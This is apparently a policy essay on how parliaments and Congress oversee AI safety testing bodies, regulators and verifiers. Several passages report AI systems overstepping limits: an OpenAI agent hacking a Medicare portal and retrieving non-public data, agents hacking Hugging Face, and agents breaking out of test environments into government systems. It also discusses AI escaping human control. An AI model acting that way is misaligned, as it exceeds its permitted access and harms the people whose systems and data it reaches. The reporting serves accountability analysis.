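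The order of the panels was well chosen. Former employees of AI companies spoke first. Members then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked them how they work with AISI. AISI and the senior officials came last. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, was due to appear on the first panel. He no longer speaks for any minister, although former officials still have duties of confidentiality. Byrne said afterwards that senior officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

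However, Parliament was not always the first to hear news about access. Narayan made his announcement about the latest models in a speech at Imperial College London the day before the hearing. He said there that ministers had been working with Washington and the developers for weeks to "retain access", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

### Which committee covers AISI now

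After Burnham broke up the science department, Byrne's committee became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) defines its remit as the expenditure, administration and policy of the new business department and its associated public bodies. AISI is in the Cabinet Office, so on a strict reading it falls outside that remit. The committee that normally examines the Cabinet Office is the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, whose main subjects are the civil service and the constitution.

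In practice, Byrne's committee covers AISI. Narayan holds his post in both departments, so the committee has good reason to question him about the institute, and the Cabinet Office sent its permanent secretary to the October hearing without insisting on the boundary between departments. But this arrangement depends on goodwill. A less cooperative minister could tell Byrne's committee that AISI belongs to another department, and tell the other committee that AI policy belongs to Byrne's.

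Onwurah, as chair of the science committee, was also still questioning Narayan in September. At least four Commons committees, including the Treasury Committee and the Liaison Committee, took up advanced AI in 2026. AISI is small and could reasonably object to repeating itself to four committees. Giving a single committee a written remit for the institute would save AISI time and remove an excuse for delay.

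Burnham has announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. Cabinet committee papers are confidential, so MPs may find it harder to learn how ministers used AISI's advice just as that advice becomes more influential.

The October hearing led quickly to a report, which Byrne's committee agreed on 10 November and published on 18 November. Its main proposal was a separate regulator. According to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, the committee also said that firms, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits on AI risk and on what evidence. By convention the government replies to such reports within two months, so its reply is due by mid-January 2027.

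### Congress and the American centre

On paper, Congress can do much more than a Commons committee. It can pass an authorisation act, which establishes a programme, defines its duties and usually limits its funding. An appropriations act then supplies the money and can attach conditions to it. Its committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has a legal right to see federal agencies' records.

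Congress has given the testing centre money but no mandate of its own. In 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, critics objected that the Commerce Department had set it up without authority from Congress. The objection was partly right. Congress had directed NIST in a 2020 act to develop measurements and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, and in March 2024 it set aside up to $10m for the institute. But no statute specified what the institute should test, what it should publish or whom it should tell. Bipartisan bills introduced in both chambers that year would have filled the gap, but none became law.

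H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is a later attempt. After the dispute over its funding it authorises $20m, but that sum is only a ceiling, because the appropriations committees can always provide less. The centre's regular allocation is roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). (Transformer's estimate of almost six times fits this if it counts the centre's 2026 loan.)

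For oversight, the centre's duties matter more than its budget. When White House officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, no act of Congress required it to publish any. Congress could add a duty to publish to the bill, or require the centre to send its assessments to the science committees when it sends them to the White House. Officials who wanted to stop the assessments from being released would then have to break the law or ask Congress to change it.

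Members of Congress began asking questions in August, but the reports had not resumed by November. A member's letter, unlike a subpoena, does not oblige anyone to answer. But a committee's majority decides whether to issue a subpoena, and in the summer of 2026 the president's party had the majority in both chambers. If the executive resists a subpoena, the dispute usually ends up in court.

The GAO is less dependent on the majority, because it gives a request from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as one from the chair. Its auditors could find out who ordered the halt, which agreements with developers are in force and whether anyone changed an assessment. That would be very useful because much of the story currently comes from unnamed sources. Such an audit often takes about a year, and the GAO can only recommend changes.

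The reported move of CAISSI's leaders towards the White House also affects Congress's access. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, who both hold Senate-confirmed posts, and people in those posts normally testify before Congress. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, who answer directly to the president, may be harder to question, because presidents of both parties have claimed that their close advisers need not testify.

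### The European Parliament and the Commission

The European Parliament oversees the AI Office through the Commission. Members can submit written questions, which the Commission is supposed to answer within six weeks, or three for priority questions. Committees can invite the responsible commissioner and officials to hearings. Each year Parliament also decides, with the help of the European Court of Auditors, whether to approve how the Commission spent the EU budget. Since the AI Office has no separate legal personality, these tools apply to it as part of a much larger institution.

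Parliament can also set up a temporary committee of inquiry to investigate alleged maladministration or breaches of EU law if a quarter of its members request it. The committee has no real power to punish a witness who stays away, so it is weaker than a congressional committee with subpoena power. Parliament's most drastic tool is a motion of censure, which forces the whole Commission to resign if it passes with two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. Members are very unlikely to bring down the Commission over a badly run model evaluation, so the threat gives them little influence over the AI Office's daily work.

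Unlike AISI and CAISSI, the European system has a review deadline set in law. The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 how the AI Office is functioning and whether it has enough powers and resources, and to report to Parliament and the member states. The Commission will be assessing its own department, and the office will have had its enforcement powers for two years by then. Even so, MEPs can prepare for a report they know is due, whereas British MPs have only Kyle's promise of updates.

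### Do hearings find anything out?

The best-known objection to direct access is that members use hearings to perform. They ask about the end of the world instead of test conditions because it is more likely to get them on the evening news. Short time limits can make this worse. In US House committees, each member usually gets five minutes with a witness, which is hardly enough to explain what a safeguard test measured, let alone dispute it.

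The British record supports part of the objection. On 8 July 2026 Byrne asked Narayan how the country could reduce its dependence on the United States, which had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks". The transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that Narayan answered at length about computer chips, diversifying suppliers and British sovereignty but did not mention the delayed models, and that Byrne's next questions were about the wider strategy. Less than two months later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. If Byrne had asked which models AISI had failed to get, and why, Parliament might have had some warning.

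Ministers can also use a hearing to make announcements. Near the start of his session with the Liaison Committee on 30 November, before anyone had asked about AI safety, Burnham, the Prime Minister, said that he had "something significant to say about AI". When Byrne then asked about companies using AI to improve AI, Burnham read out two passages from AISI's letter and set out four principles for an international agreement, according to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). De Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, had signed the letter, according to the AI Security Institute, but neither was there to explain it. That evening Burnham sent the committee a two-page letter of his own, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

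But Metcalfe's 2023 question, which was neither theatrical nor especially expert, produced a fact about the terms of access that outsiders needed. Follow-up questions can also get more information than written ones. In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer asked whether ministers would legislate now that Anthropic had released models whose safeguards AISI had bypassed. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both Mythos and Fable before launch. Narayan had refused in written answers to say that much about other companies' models.

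Hearings are therefore good for establishing who decided what and when, and for getting an official to admit that nobody has decided yet, but they are a poor way to check a test. To do that, a committee needs documents in advance, time to read them and a private conversation with the people who did the work, none of which attracts much publicity. Byrne's committee seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. It plans to keep its new inquiry open indefinitely, use letters and visits as well as hearings, and return to questions that witnesses have not answered. It can do all of this without a new law, but it still needs a minister's consent to see AISI's results.

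## The case for a statutory regulator and independent verifiers

Even with direct access, Parliament depends on goodwill, because developers choose whether to give AISI a model and ministers choose how much to tell a committee about the result. Supporters of a statutory regulator want an act of Parliament to make both the access and the reporting compulsory. A committee could then ask whether a developer submitted its model on time and whether the regulator acted on what it learned. AISI currently has no statutory duties against which anyone could judge its performance.

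Independent verifiers, who would check developers' safety claims, can make a test result more trustworthy, but only a regulator can stop a release.

### What two committees want

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members are MPs and peers, opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law protects people from harm by AI. It heard about systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without good cause and profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, concludes that many laws may apply to such systems but that no single body coordinates regulation. Byrne's business committee was more concerned with AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. It argued that AI will not spread through the economy if people don't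 trust it.

Both committees found AISI's powers inadequate. The human rights committee objected that AISI cannot demand models, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, a lawyers' summary of the report. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Such disagreements matter most for accountability, because the developer can release a model that AISI thinks is unsafe without any minister or official making a decision that Parliament could question.

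The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single, independent oversight body that would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, block launches and order dangerous products off the market. It could also publish binding codes of practice, punish companies that broke them and order remedies for individuals. AISI would remain alongside this body, with its own statutory footing, and developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to it. These recommendations appear in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

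Byrne's committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would keep AISI as the technical expert and create a separate regulator with power to require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. According to the Society for Computers & Law, a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Because the rules would apply during development, a company could not avoid them by using a dangerous model only internally.

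The committees also differ on who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Byrne's committee leaves the decision to ministers and would have the regulator enforce it. The human rights committee would have Parliament ban some uses, after a public consultation on the details. In other cases, the oversight body would decide whether a risk is unacceptable. The committee would also ban the development of systems so powerful that they might escape human control.

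Ministers are the better choice to set the general limits. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) notes that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Tests can't settle how much danger the public should bear for the sake of cheaper software or faster medical research. Companies currently make that judgement for themselves, and Byrne's committee heard that they use different safety thresholds. If the limits were published, MPs could criticise the minister who chose them and ask the regulator why it had permitted any model that exceeded them.

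### The government's position

The government had not accepted either design by the end of November. Its reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November, but *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026), an article from the law firm Brabners dated 17 November, still described the reply as expected. The reply to Byrne's committee is not due until January.

Burnham accepted part of the argument for verification when he called for independent experts to check developers. 10 Downing Street said he was offering companies AISI's expertise for independent evaluations, and that AISI would publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. But companies can decline the offer, and Byrne's committee had said that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

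The government has also rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. That makes it less likely to accept the committee's proposed power to suspend a service, even though a regulator could cut off a service to British customers without being able to turn the model off elsewhere. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, but private members' bills rarely become law without government support. According to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, he accused ministers of lacking urgency and said that waiting to see what happens would only mean noticing the risks late.

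The case for the existing approach is stronger for some harms than for others. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the human rights committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". An existing regulator may well be able to deal with an employer that misuses personal data, but no existing regulator can stop a company from releasing a model that helps people break into networks.

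### How the European law works

The EU AI Act already contains many of the powers the British committees want. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

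Enforcement usually begins under article 91, which lets the Commission request the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The office can also run an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. The Commission can demand technical access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing.

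Under article 93, the Commission can then ask a developer to meet its legal duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.

A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20bn, the maximum would be €600m. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access or supplies incomplete or misleading information, so the Commission can fine a company for withholding or misstating information without proving that its model is dangerous. Developers can challenge a fine in the EU's court.

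The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to tell whether the Commission will use its powers against a large American company, or whether the threat of a fine is enough to make companies cooperate.

The Act does not require a developer to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the office a safety report by the time of release. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Both still have to obey the Act, but the AI Office may need to ask them for information that other companies send automatically.

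MEPs can ask the Commission how many information requests it has made, how many models it has evaluated and whether it has fined anyone. They will find it harder to see evaluation results, because the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission runs the tests, decides whether a developer has broken the law and sets any fine, so its officials may be slow to admit that an earlier evaluation missed something.

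### Who chooses and pays the verifier

A verifier whom the developer chooses and pays, and who reports only to that developer, is much less free to deliver bad news than one whom a regulator appoints. The European code normally requires developers to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. Developers can skip this if the model is as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they have searched and found nobody suitable. The developer chooses the evaluators, who need no official licence, and the AI Office learns what they found through the developer's own safety report.

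California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to hire any. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it.

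Under the Californian law, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which from 2027 must send the legislature an anonymised summary every year. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so legislators may learn that incidents have become more common without learning which companies were responsible. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation. That is a small sum for the largest developers, although a public finding that a company had lied about its safety testing might hurt it more.

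If CAISSI licensed private auditors, as the draft federal bill proposes, it could exclude firms that lack the skills or have close ties to a developer. But the centre has an advocacy role and reported ties to the White House, so an auditor that depended on it for a licence might hesitate to embarrass a company the administration favoured. Trump's voluntary accord offers even less protection, because nobody can compel a signatory to hire a strict auditor.

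Medical devices show the risk of letting a manufacturer choose and pay its own verifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. EU law required it to have its quality controls certified, and it hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do so. TÜV inspected the factory repeatedly, but the company hid the fraud, and French regulators did not uncover it until 2010. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the devices themselves, though they had to investigate if they saw signs of a problem. An AI verifier that saw only the documents and model version a developer had prepared could miss problems just as serious.

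It would be better for the regulator to appoint a verifier from an approved list and pay the fee from a levy on developers. Developers would still fund the work, but they could no longer threaten to switch verifiers. The verifier would send its report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could correct errors but not suppress the findings. A parliamentary committee would receive a version without trade secrets or attack methods.

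Byrne's committee discussed verification as a safeguard, and it also hopes that the UK's expertise in testing will become the basis of an export industry in AI assurance. A successful industry could train more of the experts that regulators need. But verifiers that sell their services worldwide would want the goodwill of the few companies that build the most advanced models, so a ministry that promotes the industry should not also license it.

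### Cost and capture

New legal powers won't help much without people who know how to use them. On 4 February 2026, existing regulators told the human rights committee that they needed more money and closer cooperation, and that statutory powers alone would not solve the problem. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counted at least 13 British regulators with AI-related responsibilities. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as AISI and AI companies.

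Ludlam and her colleagues also worry that a single regulator would apply the same rules to very different industries and lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare and law. This objection is reasonable against the human rights committee's plan, which covers AI across the whole economy. It is weaker against the plan from Byrne's committee, which would place duties on designated high-risk systems. A model that can plan a cyberattack poses much the same danger whether a hospital or a law firm buys it.

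Regulation may also protect the companies it is meant to restrain. OpenAI has called for mandatory rules for the largest developers, including independent assessments and conditions under which development should slow or stop. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that rich companies can afford expensive independent testing more easily than smaller rivals can. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included independent evaluators among his principles for legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The leading companies' support gives Parliament a reason to ask who drafted the rules, though it doesn't prove that the rules would be weak. Limiting the duties to the most capable models would exempt most small firms.

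Capture can also happen through hiring. Regulators recruit from the industry because it has most of the expertise, and their staff may hope to return to better-paid jobs there. A law could require officials to sell their shares in AI companies and wait before joining one. Such rules make recruitment harder, which is a real drawback when so few people are qualified, but without them a committee would find it difficult to tell whether an official who sided with a company honestly agreed with it or was doing it a favour.

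### Whether developers would still cooperate

Supporters of voluntary testing fear that, under a statute, companies would hand over only what the law required. An act can compel a developer to submit a model, but its drafters may not know which unfinished versions or internal documents would be most useful to the testers. Anthropic volunteered material of this kind in 2025. A company's lawyers might advise against sharing such material if it could lead to a ban.

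Keeping AISI separate from the regulator partly addresses this fear, since developers may speak more freely to a tester that cannot punish them. This works only if AISI keeps some of what they tell it confidential. If AISI had to pass every finding to the regulator, companies would soon treat the two as one body. But if it could withhold serious findings, the regulator might approve a model that AISI knew to be dangerous. An act could require AISI to report serious risks to the regulator while letting it keep routine technical discussions confidential.

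The voluntary system has its own failures, as the dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed. A legal duty would at least have established whether Anthropic had to provide the model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for legislation, which suggests that they do not see legal duties as a reason to stop cooperating altogether. Either could still object to a strict law once Parliament began debating it.

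### Foreign developers

British law is harder to apply to companies based abroad. Firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, as Byrne's committee acknowledged. The usual solution is to regulate access to the market. The EU Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and generally requires foreign developers to appoint a representative there. Britain could similarly forbid companies to sell a model to British customers until AISI has tested it.

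A regulator that controls access to a market has little leverage over a developer that doesn't want to sell its model there. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so even the Commission would have had trouble using its new powers to demand it. A British duty to submit models before release could also conflict with an American request to let Washington test them first. An American company would probably obey its own government and delay its British launch. British businesses would then have to wait for a useful tool that attackers elsewhere might still obtain.

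A regulator also couldn't recall every copy of an open-weight model once the developer had published the files, and the committee expects cheap Chinese models of this kind to spread quickly. It could stop British companies from using a dangerous model, but not a criminal who had already downloaded it. These limits are a reason to seek an international agreement, but a national law would still be useful because a regulator could set conditions for the models that British hospitals, banks and government departments use.

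### One body or two

In an undated briefing, the campaign group ControlAI proposes making AISI the regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for the most advanced models. MPs would then have one body to question, and that body could act on its own test results without persuading anyone else. The briefing places AISI under DSIT, which no longer exists. That is a good argument for writing AISI's duties into law, so that they survive the next reorganisation.

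A combined body would also have to judge its own work. If it approved a model that later helped someone attack a hospital, its testers would have to investigate their own managers' decision. With two bodies, AISI could report that the regulator had ignored a warning. But they could also blame each other, with the regulator calling AISI's advice vague and AISI insisting it was clear. The human rights committee's plan could also cause confusion, because both AISI and the proposed oversight body would test models.

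British aviation separates the two roles while keeping it clear who is responsible. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes and makes safety recommendations, but it cannot order airlines or the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, to follow them. Recipients must normally reply within 90 days, saying what they have done or why they have done nothing. An AI law could require the regulator to answer AISI's serious findings in the same way, with a shorter deadline when a model is about to be released. A parliamentary committee could then compare the dates of the warning and the reply and ask the regulator to defend its decision, even if the details of the test had to stay secret.

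## Whether legislators can tell that an account is incomplete

A committee can compare the date of a warning with the date of a reply only if it knows there was a warning. When a minister refuses to answer a question, members know that something is missing. An incomplete answer that sounds complete is worse, because nothing prompts them to ask again. A minister can also give an incomplete account honestly, because the developer may not have told AISI everything.

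### What each party can leave out

Developers know the most about how they built a model, what their own tests found and how the model behaved inside the company before release. They can omit from their accounts a failed test, an incident or an entire model that they use only internally. A developer that withholds such information may avoid a delayed launch and bad publicity, and its rivals learn less about its work.

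The AI Security Institute (AISI) knows which models it asked for, which it received, what it found and what it had no time to examine. It acknowledges in its research agenda that it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because the work is sensitive. Sensitivity is a fair reason to withhold methods. But AISI also has a reason not to complain publicly about a developer that gave it an old version of a model or too little time, because that developer could give it even less access next time.

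Ministers know what AISI advised and what the US government said about access. If they leave out a developer's refusal, they avoid defending the voluntary system and embarrassing an ally. Committees have less to gain from silence because exposing a failure usually helps their members' reputations, though members of the governing party may be reluctant to criticise ministers.

These omissions accumulate. If the developer, AISI and the minister each passed on four-fifths of the serious findings that reached them, Parliament would hear about roughly half of the findings (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), although each party could truthfully say that it had shared most of what it knew.

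### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways a legislature can find out what an agency is doing wrong. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of the agency's work on their own initiative, through hearings, audits and reports. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine the agency's decisions and complain about them, and they step in when someone does.

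McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress has good reason to prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols take up members' time on agencies that have done nothing wrong, and still miss violations outside the sample they examine. Alarms direct members to problems that voters care about, and members get the credit for fixing them.

Legislators can rely on complaints to reveal an agency's failures if somebody outside the agency notices the harm and has a reason to report it. A farmer who wrongly loses a subsidy will notice and can complain to his representative. Hardly anyone outside AISI and the developer would notice a weak test of an AI model. The people best placed to report one are the developer's employees, who may lose their jobs for doing so, and AISI's testers, who work for the minister. Parliament has instead relied on journalists, as it did over AISI's access problems in 2024 and the American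 request in September 2026.

Routine checks, or "police patrols", would suit AI testing better than McCubbins and Schwartz's general argument suggests. There are only a few dozen models to cover, so a committee could ask AISI every quarter which ones it had tested. The National Audit Office could examine a random sample of evaluations in more depth.

### A late alarm in Australia

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another government institute. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages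 of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days later.

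In a fairly frank email, OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, and it offered supporting evidence. But it sent the email at 2.42am to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

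Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. On 6 October a parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who apologised. The company admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). When members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon replied that his colleagues had considered the breach a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported.

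The email came 83 days after the breach, which OpenAI had documented internally within 54 days. A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by at least four weeks. Only better monitoring could have shortened the rest of the delay. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that it told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours.

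OpenAI searched for incidents and reported this breach, and the documents do not show that it meant to hide it. But the timeline contains no sign that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion by itself, so the agency depended on the company that had caused the breach to report it. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found nothing similar. That is reassuring if the search was thorough, but the 12 members of the committee could not repeat it.

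Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to reveal it. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled the emails only on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. Members could then see how long the company and the government had each taken, which they could not have learned from Kwon's apology alone.

Britain could have the same problem. In September Onwurah asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face hack and whether he thought they were adequate. A planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make organisations such as essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. But this would do little good if the victim hasn't noticed the attack, as happened with Services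 Australia. The developer whose agent carried out the attack should also have to report it.

### What silence means

In theory, legislators could learn something even from a developer that publishes nothing. Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality may end up revealing bad news even when no law requires it.

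Suppose that AISI scores every model from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous), that each score is equally common, and that each developer decides whether to publish its own score. If nobody published, MPs would assume the average, 3. Developers with a 1 or a 2 would therefore gain by publishing. The remaining models would average 4, so the developers with a 3 would publish too. That would leave an average of 4.5, and the developers with a 4 would follow. Only those with a 5 would stay silent, so MPs would know that any unpublished score was a 5.

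The result holds only if everyone knows that a test took place, developers can't fake a score, and publishing puts little burden on them. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that the reasoning fails when the audience isn't sure whether the seller has any information to disclose. A developer with a bad score can then pass for one whose model nobody tested.

Take 100 models, of which AISI tests 50. It makes a serious finding about a fifth of those, and only the good results come out:

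| | Number of models | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, no serious finding | 40 | Yes |
| Tested, serious finding | 10 | No |
| Not tested | 50 | No |

MPs see nothing about 60 models, and AISI has a serious finding about ten of them. The chance that AISI has a serious finding about any one of the 60 is therefore one in six, which is not much higher than the one in ten that MPs would have assumed before looking at what was public. But if MPs knew that AISI had tested one of these models, they could be certain that it had a serious finding about that model.

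More generally, if *t* is the share of models that AISI tests and *q* is the share of tested models with a serious finding, the chance is *tq* / (*tq* + 1 − *t*). If AISI tested 90 of the 100 models, the chance would rise to 18/28, or about 64%. MPs can therefore learn more from silence when testing is routine.

A finding is also different from a danger. If a fifth of the untested models had equally serious problems, 20 of the 60 silent models would be dangerous, and nobody would yet know about half of those. (Even a clean result can miss a problem, so the real number could be higher.)

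MPs can infer even less from silence when ministers refuse to give a "running commentary" on any model, good or bad. If ministers withheld every result, silence about a model that AISI had definitely tested would not change MPs' original estimate of one in five. Withholding every result may protect developers from unfair suspicion, but it gives the same protection to a developer whose model is dangerous.

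Outsiders can be unsure whether a test has taken place or will. In September 2026, ITPro reported in a headline that OpenAI and Anthropic "could withhold" new models, and in the same article's summary that AISI "won't be granted access". An MP who read the article could not have told whether a missing result meant that a model had done badly or that it had not been tested.

### When concealment pays

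A law can make concealment less attractive by punishing it. The usual condition, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968, is that concealment does not pay when

*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *g* is what the concealer gains. It assumes that the company weighs up the costs and cares only about the average outcome.

Suppose that hiding a bad result would save a developer €60m by avoiding a delayed launch. If the developer had a turnover of €20bn, the EU AI Act would allow a fine of up to €600m, so concealment would lose money on average once the chance of detection passed 10%. If the Commission was likely to impose only a quarter of the maximum, the chance of detection would have to exceed 40%. California's maximum penalty of $1m per violation could not deter this developer by itself, even if detection were certain.

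Under voluntary access, a developer that declines a test breaks no law, so *F* includes only damage to its reputation and the risk that Parliament will respond with stricter rules. Both can seriously harm a company that wants government customers, but only if somebody finds out. Statutory access adds a legal penalty to *F* and makes detection more likely, because testers can insist on seeing the model and the documents.

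OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed old runs. A law that punished such a breach severely but did not require these reviews would give the next company a reason to skip them. The law should require developers to search for incidents, and reduce the penalty for developers that report them promptly. Kwon said that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations".

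A British minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should offer to resign, but this threat deters omissions much less than lies. A minister who does not mention that a developer refused to let a model be tested has often said nothing false, and MPs are unlikely to discover the omission.

### Burnham's evidence on future risk

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had warned that AI could outrun human control. His evidence was harder to check than an ordinary test result because it was mostly about the future. The AISI letter he quoted appeared online at 15:24 that afternoon, so members could check his quotation but had little or no time to prepare questions from the public version.

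The letter drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations, according to a summary by the business publication Inc. Russia (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher oversaw agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

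Much of this data came from the developers' own estimates. AISI also told Burnham that companies decide for themselves how much risk to accept, and that outsiders often cannot check whether the companies keep to those limits. When the government published the letter, MPs could compare the Prime Minister's account with AISI's, but they still could not check AISI's figures against the companies' records.

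Burnham also told the committee that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools", although the authorities had not yet determined who was behind it, WSOC-TV (2026) reported. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but gave no breakdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026).

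| Claim | What MPs could check | What they would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI could outpace human control | Whether Burnham quoted AISI accurately | AISI's reasoning in full, its earlier advice and any internal disagreement |
| AI does a growing share of AI research | Whether AISI's figures matched those the companies had published | The companies' records, their counting rules and an independent recount |
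| Current safety techniques may not be adequate | AISI's published work on safeguards | Its unpublished results and a list of models it could not test |
| Reports of AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in November | Very little | Monthly totals, the definition of "AI-assisted" and any change in how organisations report |
| The attackers used AI against the department | That the department had taken services offline | The investigators' technical findings, when ready |

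Even with everything in the right-hand column, MPs could not have proved a forecast right or wrong that day. They could have asked AISI what it expected to see by the middle of 2027 and what would change its view. They could also have asked about the possible obstacles to rapid progress that AISI had named, including shortages of computing power and new training data. These questions might still give too little warning. AISI also told Burnham that signs of AI systems improving themselves might become available only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relayed a Politico report.

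The letter supported Burnham's policy, so it was good news for him in Grossman and Milgrom's terms, even though it was alarming for everyone else. MPs therefore cannot infer that he would be as quick to publish a letter in which AISI criticised his policy. They should also ask whether AISI had given him more reassuring evidence that he left out.

### The disclosures that would help most

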